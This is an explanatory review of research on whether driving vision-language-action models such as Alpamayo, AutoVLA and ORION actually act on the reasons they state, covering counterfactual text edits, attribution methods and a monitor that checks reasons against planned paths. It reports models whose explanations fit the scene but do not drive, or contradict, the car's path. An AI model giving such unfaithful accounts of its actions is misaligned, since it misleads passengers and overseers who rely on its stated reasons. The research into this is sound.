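Nobody appears to have run a planting test on a driving system's stored scenes. The rates from Wikipedia questions can't be used as estimates for driving, because a stored scene can influence the system's stated reason without containing it. The test would also need a system that names the scene behind each reason. RAG-Driver doesn't report which of its two retrieved clips it used, so the test would have no citation to check.

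## Does a driving model's stated reason steer the car?

A planting test works only on a system that names its sources, but an engineer can test whether the stated reason affects the action in any driving model that writes a reason before it plans a path. In October 2026, Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported such tests on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

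### How text can reach the planner

All four models write text before they produce a trajectory, but the text reaches the planner in different ways. AutoVLA generates a single sequence of tokens, first its reasoning and then its trajectory, which is made up of short movements from a fixed list. The reasoning is therefore part of the input the model uses to plan.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models have a separate planner. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives the order of events as

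[o_image, o_egomotion, Reason, τ]

Here o_image stands for the camera images, o_egomotion for the car's recent motion, Reason for the text and τ for the trajectory. Each item depends on the ones before it. A vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, takes the images and writes a short "chain of causation" linking a decision to its cause, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." A second network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it into a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. It works from Cosmos-Reason's output, which carries information about the images as well as the sentence. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the decisions in the text should "directly condition or control" the path.

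ORION connects language to driving less directly. Its language model answers several rounds of questions about the scene, then passes a single vector to a separate planner. The planner never receives the text of these answers, so they can affect the car's path only by changing that vector.

Manalu and colleagues left out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't use the reasoning. In a design like that, the text can't affect how the car drives. They also left out Impromptu, which fills in a fixed template instead of giving a reason specific to the scene, and AutoDrive-R², which has no separate decision sentence to edit.

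In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the main weakness of reasoning in language is that it is only weakly coupled to action. They warn that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action. Even when the planner receives the text, the model may have learned in training to plan from the images and ignore the text, and only an experiment can show whether it did.

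### Five edits and a paraphrase

In the KAIST experiment, each model first writes its own reason and plans a path. The researchers then replace the reason with an edited version and have the model plan again from the same images, with the same random seed. They used five edits:

| Edit | What replaces the model's reason |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless punctuation of the same length |
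| Swap | A decision sentence from a different scene |
| Mistake | A rewrite with a different decision, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left" |
| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision, such as "no need to stop" |

They measured the change with average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching points on two paths:

ADE(a, a′) = (1/H) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖

Here wᵢ and w′ᵢ are the i-th points on paths a and a′, and H is the number of points. If two paths start together and separate steadily until they are 2 metres apart, the ADE is about 1 metre. Researchers normally use ADE to compare a model's path with a human driver's. Manalu and colleagues compared two paths from the same model, so a high value means the path changed, not necessarily that it got worse.

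A path can also shift a little when the reason changes only in wording. To allow for this, the researchers had another language model paraphrase each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = ADE(a_edited, a_self) − ADE(a_paraphrase, a_self)

The path a_self comes from the model's own unedited reason. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the edit is 0.6 metres. A negative value means the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

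To judge whether 0.6 metres is a large shift, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras, which was 3.28 metres on average for Alpamayo-1.5. They then expressed the effect of each text edit as a share of the blanking effect. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and both Alpamayo models and AutoVLA on 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds.

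### Missing text and changed meaning

The table converts the published effects into percentages of the effect of blanking the camera. The swap, mistake and negate edits change the meaning of the stated reason, while the delete and filler edits remove it.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
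| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted much more when text was missing or meaningless (15.65% on average) than when its meaning changed (3.26%). AutoVLA counts twice in these averages, once for each dataset, but the pattern also holds for ORION alone. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

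Deleting a reason matters more than reversing it, likely because these models nearly always had text in that position during training, so an empty or meaningless passage is an unfamiliar input that disturbs the planning. An engineer who deleted AutoVLA's reasoning and saw the path change might mistakenly conclude that the reasoning had been steering the car, when most reversals of the stated decision would have changed the path far less.

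Alpamayo-1.5 gives the best evidence that a stated reason can affect a path. All three changes of meaning clearly moved the path, by 14.5% to 19.5% as much as blanking did. But deleting the sentence moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. The sentence can therefore pull the path away from what the images suggest when the two conflict, but the model seems able to plan much the same path without it. In ordinary use, the sentence comes from the same images as the path and usually agrees with them, so it may add very little, although a passenger would naturally take it as the reason for the car's action.

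The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The difference between them suggests that further training can make a path depend more on the meaning of the text. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to be sure that reinforcement learning was the cause.

### Is a fifth of the blanking effect small?

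Manalu and colleagues interpret these effects as weak coupling. That is hard to judge because they compare the effects with that of blanking the cameras, which removes nearly all the model's information about the road. An edit with a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras could still matter a great deal for safety.

The mistake edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres and its endpoint by an average of 2.1 metres, after allowing for the paraphrase. A car travelling at 36 km/h would cover 64 metres in the path's 6.4 seconds if it kept its speed, but would stop after 20 metres if it braked at 2.5 m/s². If the path fully followed a change from "stop" to "proceed", its endpoint would therefore move by 44 metres, compared with the measured average of 2.1 metres.

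But some of the edits reversed a decision to move half a metre to one side. For those, a shift of 0.64 metres could mean that the path fully matched the edited reason. The published averages combine changes of speed with changes of direction, so they don't show how often a model followed the edited reason. ADE also doesn't measure direction, so a path that moved left after the text changed to "nudge right" would count as much as one that moved right.

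A count of reversals would be more useful to a crash investigator than an average distance. It would show how often, in scenes where the model planned to stop, the path continued past the stopping point after the reason changed to "proceed".

### Stated direction and planned direction

A simpler check, which requires no editing, uses scenes where a model's stated reason commits it to moving left or right, and compares that direction with the side where its planned path ends. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

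The median path endpoints show the same pattern. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's endpoints for a stated left and a stated right were 7.06 metres apart. The gap was 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1.

There is a good objection to the Alpamayo figures. "Nudge left" usually means moving left within the lane or relative to it, while the Alpamayo models record their paths relative to the direction the car is facing at the start. On a right-hand bend, a car can nudge left in its lane and still end up to the right of where it began. After travelling a distance s around a bend of radius R, the car has moved sideways by about

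s² / 2R

At 36 km/h the path is 64 metres long, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the endpoint about 4 metres sideways. Even a bend with a radius of 2 kilometres moves it 1 metre, enough to cancel a typical nudge. A car may also nudge around a stopped truck and return to the middle of its lane within the six seconds, so the endpoint would show no nudge.

Manalu and colleagues classified each path by its endpoint and describe no correction for the shape of the road. The effects of bends should partly cancel out across many scenes, since there is no obvious reason for a stated left to occur mainly on right-hand bends. If the model carried out its nudges, the median endpoints for stated left and stated right should therefore differ by roughly the size of a left nudge plus a right one. The gap of 0.01 metres is evidence against this, but not decisive. If bends made the endpoints in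 each group vary by about 5 metres, the standard error of the gap would be about 1 metre, so chance could hide a real difference of that size.

The objection also explains part of AutoVLA's better score. Its 7-metre gap suggests that many of its statements were about full turns at junctions, which are easy to identify from an endpoint. The test may therefore compare AutoVLA's turns with Alpamayo's nudges. Alpamayo-1.5's score of 71 out of 155 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the model contradicted itself in the other 84 scenes. Measuring each path from the centre of its lane would answer the objection.

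The text edits avoid this problem because each compares two paths on the same road, where the bend affects both equally. That makes them better evidence about Alpamayo than the direction count.

AutoVLA's results also show why a match between words and motion is weak evidence that the words had any effect. Its paths nearly always went in the direction its text indicated, but most changes to the text's meaning barely altered them. A common cause would explain both findings. The model receives a driving instruction as part of its input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, without either affecting the other. Someone who compared AutoVLA's explanations with its driving would see that they nearly always match, and could easily assume that the explanations influenced the driving.

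*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency of reasoning and action by 37%. This does not by itself show that the stated reasons steer the car, because a model can become more consistent either by following its reasons more closely or by writing reasons that better describe the path it would have planned anyway.

### Taking the truck out of the picture

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on the scene. They removed the object named in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image in which it appeared. They chose ObjectClear, an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, after five people rated it 4.61 out of 5 for realism and accuracy, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for two alternatives. They then reran the model, which wrote a new reason and planned a new path. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5,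 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

None of the new reasons described the missing object as present or relevant. This is a good result because it means the models were responding to objects in the images when they named them. RAG-Driver, by contrast, once produced an explanation that a car was slowing for a stop sign that did not exist.

But the new paths did not always fit the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck removed, its stated plan was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The road was identical in both runs, so a bend can't explain this mismatch. The researchers inspected all the edited scenes but did not publish how often such mismatches occurred, so the test doesn't show how common they are.

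An explanation can accurately describe the scene without affecting how the car drives. A passenger watching such a system would see explanations that mentioned the truck while it was there and dropped it once it had gone, which would look like strong evidence that they gave the car's real reasons for acting.

### The green-light test

A different experiment, in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026), found that the text had no influence on Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others: a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, a red light that required emergency braking, a decision to accelerate hard, a left turn and a right turn.

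Alpamayo-1.5 produced nearly the same path each time, though a planner that used the text should have produced five clearly different paths. The researchers then hid the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both, and still found "no measurable spread". A second driving model, OpenREAD, also did not follow the reasons when it had images, but began to follow them when the images were hidden.

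When Chembu and colleagues removed the reason but kept the other inputs, Alpamayo-1.5's path was essentially unchanged, as in the KAIST experiment. The two studies had conflicting results on whether a false reason can change the path, which several differences in method might explain.

The simplest explanation is that a test on one scene can easily miss an effect that varies between scenes. If a false reason moved the path by 3.2 metres in one scene out of five and had no effect in the rest, the average would be 0.64 metres, which is what Manalu and colleagues found for the mistake edit. Four out of five single-scene tests would then show no effect. The chosen scene may also have been unusually hard for text to influence, because a visible green light and a car that is already accelerating are both clear reasons to keep driving.

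The two studies also used different reasons, images and outcome measures. Manalu and colleagues made controlled edits to sentences the model had just written, and used a dataset in Alpamayo's native format. Chembu and colleagues injected reasons for entirely different behaviour and used nuScenes, which has a different camera set-up. The model may have given less weight to text unlike its own. Chembu and colleagues judged whether the plotted paths visibly spread apart, and a shift of half a metre is hard to see on a plot that covers tens of metres.

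None of this fully explains why Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the injected text when both the images and the recent motion were hidden, since the text was then almost its only information about the scene. The action expert may fall back on a default path when its main inputs are missing. A fault that kept the text from reaching the action expert would also produce this result, but Manalu and colleagues reduced that risk by first feeding each model's own reason back through the same procedure and checking the output.

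The KAIST result deserves more weight because it comes from hundreds of scenes and has a paraphrase control. In the main text, Chembu and colleagues reasonably limit their conclusion to four models on this one scene. But in the appendix they say Alpamayo's planner uses vision and recent motion "but never the rationale", which one scene isn't enough to establish.

The rest of their benchmark tests whether models understand causes in traffic, with 7,285 questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Alpamayo is built on, answered 70.6% correctly. So a driving model can write fluent causal sentences and still do poorly on causal questions about the same kind of scene.

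Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models and found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path (r = −0.1). They conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but this evidence is weak. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model's text affects its own path, so the edits are more useful.

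### Training without the reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied the problem through training. They propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", which holds that driving models learn to write reasons as a by-product and plan mostly from simpler cues. The main cues are the car's speed, recent positions and navigation goal, which the models receive as text.

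To test this, they built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from real drives and trained several versions of the same models, each missing a different part of the information. Removing the speed, history and navigation cues greatly reduced the planning scores, while removing the reasoning had only a minor effect. A model given only those cues, without images or reasoning, planned at least as well as the full version.

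That last result is alarming if it describes how a car would drive, since a planner without images can't stop for a school bus. It also reflects a weakness in the test, because on most stretches of road a car's next few seconds follow closely from its last few, so a model can score well without images. Song and colleagues tried to avoid this by including many turns and busy crossings, but a quarter of their samples were still simple cases such as standing still.

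How the training reasons were written may have contributed to the decoupling. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the scene and the path that the human driver went on to take, with a prompt to explain that path. A model trained on such examples learns to write text that fits a known outcome, much as the workers who wrote the BDD-X explanations did, and that task doesn't require the path to come from the text.

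Song and colleagues also measured the models' attention and found that planning drew mostly on the cues and little on the reasoning. Attention is only indirect evidence of influence, because a model can attend to a passage that doesn't change its output. Song and colleagues also propose a test that slightly alters the car's reported speed or past positions. If planning then gets much worse, the model was relying too heavily on those cues. But a good planner should respond to the car's speed, so the test is convincing only when the response is out of proportion to the change.

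Manalu and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. Comparing models trained with and without reasons shows whether learning to reason improves planning, but not whether a given model's path depends on the sentence it has just written. The same limitation applies to the best evidence on the other side. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning on difficult cases than a version that only plans paths, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation. Those gains are a good reason to train with explanations, but they could come entirely from what the model learned about traffic during that training, even if no explanation it writes affects the car's path.

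The experiments support a weaker claim than the full hypothesis. The meaning of the text had a clear effect on Alpamayo-1.5, so the text is not always a by-product. But the researchers did not find any model in which the stated reason was the main influence on the path.

### Why a better source cannot repair this link

None of these models retrieves laws or past scenes, so the experiments can only show whether a justification shapes the action, not whether a retrieved source shapes the justification. RAG-Driver writes its reason before its control signal, so the reason could influence the signal, much as in AutoVLA, but nobody appears to have tested this by editing RAG-Driver's reasons.

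The results still matter for retrieval, because a better source can't improve the driving if the stated reason has little effect on it. If the car in Austin has a planner like ORION's, replacing its sentence about the statute with the opposite claim would barely change its planned path. Finding the statute more reliably, quoting it more precisely or keeping it up to date would improve the sentence but not the braking.

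If a model's stated reason decides the car's path in one stop out of five, a source that affects the path only through that reason can decide it in at most one stop out of five. Only a change to the planner or its training could raise that limit; even a perfect search engine would not.

A retrieved statute could still affect the braking directly, but the stated reason would not explain that effect. A better source could also make the stated reason more convincing. Passengers who judge driving by its explanations, as Kaufman and colleagues' participants did, might then gain confidence in the braking from a stated reason that had no effect on it.

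### Alpamayo on the road

Carmakers already plan to use Alpamayo in large numbers of cars. *Future Volvos Will Have Door To Door Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA was the first car to launch with NVIDIA's Alpamayo software. Volvo plans to use it in a next-generation model within the decade, starting with a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Anderson describes the software's ability to reason and explain its actions as a key attribute, but the KAIST results call that ability into question.

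*Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen the software for a planned fleet of at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis. The first cars should start collecting data in Madrid in 2027, initially without riders, if regulators approve. Germany and France are the next markets.

NVIDIA has also made the models easier for other companies to adopt. According to Mitchell's *Nvidia opens Alpamayo 2 Super for self-driving use* (2026), NVIDIA released that model in August 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, and is extending the licence to the rest of the family, which it had previously aimed at research and development. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) described Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model for use inside the car. This model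 takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 metres.

Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computing power in routine driving by writing a reason only when one is needed. This is sensible engineering, but some actions will have no reason recorded at the time, so the system can explain them only afterwards.

The published experiments covered Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, so newer models may do better or worse. The complete software also differs from the tested models. Lambert reports that it combines "reasoning AI" with classical perception and planning. If a classical planner can change or replace the model's path, a stated reason that influenced the model might still not explain what the car did.

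NVIDIA built a separate model, AlpaJudge, to score the quality of the reasoning, and uses the scores to choose training examples and reward better text. The scores are calibrated against human judgments of the reasoning, so a sentence could score well without affecting the car's path. Because the Alpamayo models are openly available, a carmaker or regulator could repeat the KAIST edits on the version it plans to use or approve, and count how often a car that was going to stop for a school bus still stops after its stated reason is replaced with one for driving on.

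## Can a justification be made to depend on its evidence?

If a justification depends on a retrieved source, it should change when the source is missing. Engineers can check this with a removal test on any system whose retrieved material they control. They run a scene with everything the search returned and record the stated reason and planned path. They then delete one item, such as the Texas statute on school buses, and run the scene again with the same random seed. Finally, they put the statute back, delete an irrelevant item of similar length, such as a section on parking fees, and run the scene a third time.

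The third run is the control. Any deletion shortens the input and shifts the remaining text, which can change the output by itself, as the KAIST researchers found when they deleted driving models' reasons. Averaged over many scenes, the two effects of a source are

reason effect = P(reason changes | source deleted) − P(reason changes | irrelevant item deleted)

path effect = ADE(τ, τ₋ₛ) − ADE(τ, τ₋ₖ)

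τ is the path planned from the full input, τ₋ₛ is the path planned without the source, and τ₋ₖ is the path planned without the irrelevant item. ADE is again the average distance between matching points on two paths.

In an invented example of 200 school-bus scenes, deleting the statute changes the stated reason in 130 scenes and deleting the parking section changes it in 10, so the reason effect is 65% − 5% = 60 percentage points. Deleting the statute moves the path by an average of 0.42 metres and deleting the parking section moves it by 0.38 metres, so the path effect is 0.04 metres. In this example, the statute affects most of the explanations but has almost no effect on the driving. An engineer who skipped the parking-section control would have estimated the path effect at 0.42 metres, about ten times too high.

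### When two sources agree

The test fails if the search also returns a paragraph of the driver's handbook with the same rule. Deleting either text leaves the other, so the justification stays the same. Neither source then seems to have any effect, although deleting both might change the justification.

Testing every combination of sources would solve this, but n sources have 2ⁿ combinations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider testing them all impractical for long answers and large collections of text. Driving systems often retrieve much less. RAG-Driver retrieves two clips, which have four combinations. DriveReg retrieves five sentences, which have 32. Testing all 32 would take about a minute per scene at DriveReg's reported speed of 2 seconds per decision.

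For larger collections, Qi and colleagues describe ContextCite, a method that removes different sets of passages, at least 32 times, and fits a linear formula to the results. In the school-bus case, the justification remains in three of the four combinations of statute and handbook, and an ordinary linear fit gives each text a weight of 0.5. These weights correctly show that both texts matter, but not that either alone would have been enough.

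Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure that separately. Let A(S) be the model's accuracy when it has only a set of passages S, A(C) its accuracy with all the passages, and A(∅) its accuracy with none. Then

sufficiency = (A(S) − A(∅)) / (A(C) − A(∅))

necessity = (A(C) − A(C without S)) / (A(C) − A(∅))

In one test on Llama 3 8B, the passage that a method called TokenShapley ranked highest had a sufficiency of 0.46 and a necessity of only 0.06. That passage alone could provide nearly half the benefit of the full context, but removing it made little difference because the other passages could make up for it.

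### A source that nobody can delete

A model's parameters can also duplicate the content of a retrieved source, and an engineer can't remove that copy for a test. If the model learned the school-bus rule in training, deleting both the statute and the handbook may not change its output.

Trinh and colleagues compared models before and after extra training on cybersecurity documents. The test questions came with three passages from those documents and three that the models had not trained on. The researchers applied four attribution methods, which score how much each passage contributed to an answer. For Llama 3 8B, the passage rankings before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of the change may come from other effects of the training. The researchers conclude that the scores can't show whether information in an answer came from a passage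 or from the model's training.

They count a near-zero score for a supporting passage as a failure because the passage still contains the knowledge behind the answer. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to verify the answer. But for an investigator who wants to know whether the car's explanation depended on the statute, the near-zero score is correct, since the explanation would have been the same without the statute. The investigator still can't tell from the score whether the model ignored the statute or used it while also having the rule in memory.

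The removal test is therefore most informative with evidence the model could not have learned in training, such as a notice of a temporary speed limit introduced last week. If the justification includes the new limit only when the model is given the notice, the limit must have come from the notice.

### Tracing an answer through the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can estimate a source's influence without testing so many combinations. Qi and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, does this in two steps. It first finds the words in an answer that depend on the retrieved documents, by comparing the model's predictions with and without them:

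mᵢ = KL(Pᵢ with documents ‖ Pᵢ without documents)

Pᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for word i, and KL measures how far apart the two sets are. Suppose the model is choosing between "stop" and "slow", and gives "stop" a probability of 0.90 with the statute and 0.50 without it. The score is then about 0.37. If the probability without the statute is 0.88, the score is only 0.002. MIRAGE selects words whose scores are unusually high for that answer.

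For each selected word, MIRAGE then finds the word the model would most likely have written without the documents. It calculates how strongly each piece of the retrieved text affects the gap between the two words' probabilities, and cites the documents containing the most influential pieces. It gives no citation for a word the model would have written anyway, which is close to what Wallat and colleagues recommend for statements from memory.

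In one case, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad could prevent false alarms. The document it cited explained how to use the code to silence an alarm that had already gone off. An automatic support checker also linked the statement to that document, but MIRAGE found no source that had influenced the statement.

On longer answers from the Zephyr model, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 on a combined measure of citation quality, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. For Llama 2 the gain was much smaller, from 26.0 to 27.6. An automatic checker judged whether the cited text supported the answer, so these gains are in the correctness of the citations. They don't establish that MIRAGE finds the text that caused the answer, and its sensitivity scores only approximate the effect of removing text.

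Later work looks for signs of an answer's source elsewhere in the model. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare internal states with and without the documents, and can detect whether training on a text left a trace. Their method doesn't certify the source of any single answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how a model identifies where its answer came from when a user asks. The model might reread the document, judge the answer from its own knowledge or use information it stored while answering. Changing source-related information in that stored state changed which source supplied the answer, even when the instructions called for a different one. That makes the stored state a promising place to look for a reliable "model memory" label.

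Adjusting the model itself to improve citations has had limited success. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components of Llama-3.1-8B involved in citing, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4% on questions that needed several documents.

These methods examine the link from evidence to justification, but not the link to the car's action. All the studies used text answers, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a retrieved driving clip.

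### Choosing the evidence before writing

Instead of tracing an answer back to its sources, a system can choose the evidence first and write from it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. The model selects short passages from the documents.
2. It groups them into a plan, with one group for each sentence.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group and the sentences before it.

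The selected passages then become the citations. In question answering with Google's Gemini, an automatic checker found support for 79% of sentences, compared with 50% when the model wrote and cited at the same time. A version that combined planning and writing reached 89%. But in summarization, the share of supported sentences fell from 89% to 80%, and to 73% with the combined version. The citations were far shorter, which cut the time people needed to check facts by more than half.

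Writing from selected passages makes the generated text more likely to depend on them, but doesn't guarantee it. In the version with Gemini, the writing step marks the selected passages within the documents and leaves much of the surrounding text in place. The model can use that surrounding text, or its own memory, and the selected passage will still appear as the citation.

*MegaMem* (2026) describes a stricter system for searching very large collections. Its answering model receives only the selected evidence and is told to use nothing else. A separate step then keeps only the documents that directly support the finished answer. This reduced the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without affecting answer quality. The step can't cite something found afterwards, because it chooses only from documents the model received. But it checks only whether a document supports the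 answer, so it could still keep one that merely agrees with the model's memory.

A car could use the same approach by giving the component that writes its explanations only the relevant statute and a list of detected facts. The justification would then depend more on that evidence, because the component would have less other information to draw on. However, the planner could still act on the camera images alone. Neither paper tested a driving system.

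### Rewards for citations and for matching words

Reinforcement learning could make citations more faithful if the reward depended on them. Khan and Bhuyan propose running their planting test during training and subtracting a penalty whenever the citation moves to the passage with the planted words. The reward could be

R = answer score − λ × (1 if the citation follows the planted words, otherwise 0)

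where λ sets the size of the penalty. The test needs no human or language model as a judge, though it does need a second answer for each training example.

Nobody has yet reported using this reward, and a model trained with it might learn only to ignore words added at the end of a passage, where the test always puts them. It might also keep answering from memory and learn to cite the passage with the best overall match. A reward based on the removal test would be closer to the goal, since the model would score well only if its statement changed when the cited passage was missing. Either reward would address the link from evidence to justification, but neither has been tried on retrieved evidence in driving.

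To link justification to action, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 with a reward for agreement between its reasoning and its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reconstructs the check for agreement from its published description. Software converts the reasoning and the path into labels for actions such as braking or turning left. The two agree if the path includes every action in the reasoning, in the same order.

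Their version was poor at detecting whether the path matched the text. Among 100 examples from Alpamayo-1.5, it caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matches. This version may differ from NVIDIA's procedure. Also, if Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with a similar reward, training would already have removed many of the mismatches that such a rule can catch. Even so, a reward this inaccurate would often reinforce the wrong behavior.

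### Why agreement does not show causation

A path can match a stated decision without depending on it. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove that training on recorded drives alone can't rule this out. Let P(x, c) be the path that a planner produces for scene x and stated decision c. The recording contains only one decision for each scene, the expert driver's, which we can write as c*(x). Now define a second planner

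P′(x, c) = P(x, c*(x))

which works out the expert's decision from the scene and ignores the stated one. Both planners produce the same path for every training example, so they have the same training error. Adding more recorded drives doesn't help, because each new scene also comes with only one decision. This is a convincing explanation for why the KAIST edits had so little effect on some models.

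A model's stated decisions can also match its actions often by chance if it makes the same decision most of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that ORION's stated decision on whether to slow down contradicted its planned path in 23.8% of frames. If the two had been unrelated but each had still indicated slowing down as often as it did, they would have disagreed in about 25% of frames, so they agreed hardly more often than chance.

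Forcing a model to state a different decision is a much better test. SimLingo, another driving model, normally writes a commentary on its own driving. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the decision in that commentary, the model's path followed the new decision in 32% of cases on average. The same model followed explicit instructions in 94% to 100% of cases, so it could drive according to words but usually did not follow its commentary.

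### Commit2Drive: binding the planner to a decision

Zhang and colleagues at Durham University designed Commit2Drive so that the planner has to use the stated decision. A small language model receives short facts from the car's perception system, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego." It then chooses whether to stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate, and adds a target, such as a stopping distance of 16 metres. If the perception system reports a red light for the car's lane, software rules out keeping speed and accelerating.

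A lookup table converts the decision and its target into a numerical code and a suggested series of speeds. The planner combines these with its own information about the scene to produce the path.

The main innovation is the training data. For each recorded scene, software keeps the expert's route but changes the speeds to create a version for every other decision that is physically possible. It discards versions that would cause a collision or break one of its traffic rules. The planner then trains on all the remaining versions. Because the same scene may have one version for "stop" and another for "keep speed", the planner can't fit both if it ignores the decision.

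Over ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision contradicted its planned path in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When the researchers forced a decision, Commit2Drive's path followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Without the additional training paths, the planner followed every forced decision in only 32.4% of frames. Because the researchers changed the decision themselves, the forced-decision results show that the decision controls Commit2Drive's planned speed.

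Overall driving quality did not suffer. Commit2Drive's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, was 78.50, compared with MindDrive's published score of 78.04 and the 73.24 it scored when Zhang and colleagues reran it on their own hardware. SimLingo, which was trained on a different dataset, scored 85.07 even though its commentary contradicted its plan in about half of frames. A system can evidently drive well even when its explanations often don't match its plan.

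Training a planner to follow its stated decision more closely may make it less safe when that decision is wrong. In tests on recorded scenes, Commit2Drive's additional training paths lowered the collision rate of its planned paths from 1.08% to 0.50% when it was given correct decisions, taken from the expert's drive. When the decisions came from an earlier version of its language model, the rate rose from 1.16% to 1.31%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

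The car's motion over the next few seconds also contradicted the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. Commit2Drive makes a new plan at every step, so a later plan can quickly replace the one a passenger has just read about. A screen that showed every decision would often be wrong about what the car was about to do.

Commit2Drive makes the planned speed depend on the stated speed decision. It doesn't cover steering or make the plan depend on the reason for the decision. If the stated decision were to slow for a cyclist, the path would depend on "slow" but not necessarily on the cyclist. Commit2Drive also uses no retrieved evidence.

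Another approach is to have the model reason without words. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), a model reasoned by proposing short movements and predicting how nearby road users would respond. This brings the reasoning closer to the action, and the model drove better than versions that reasoned in text. But this reasoning produces no text for a passenger to read or for a source to support.

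### Checking the words against the path

A monitor can check a driving model for mismatches without changing how the model works. Yu, Feng and Elbaum built one in August 2026 and tested it on Alpamayo-1.5. Their monitor has to turn phrases such as "nudge left" into something software can measure, even when the road bends.

The monitor takes the possible routes from a detailed map and chooses the one that best fits the planned path:

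route = the candidate j with the smallest Σₖ eₖⱼ²

where eₖⱼ is the distance of the path's k-th point to the left or right of the centre of route j. It then gives a language model the stated reason, the car's speeds and positions, and these distances. The language model acts as a judge and rates the match from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

In one example, the stated reason was to nudge left around a trash bin. The monitor correctly accepted the path, since the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path seems to contradict the stated reason if measured from the car's original heading, because the road curved right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of that heading. The KAIST count of left and right movements lacked this correction for road shape.

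The researchers labelled 150 stated reasons by hand and found that 50 were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support. They tested the monitor on the other 100, 26 of which did not match the path.

| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
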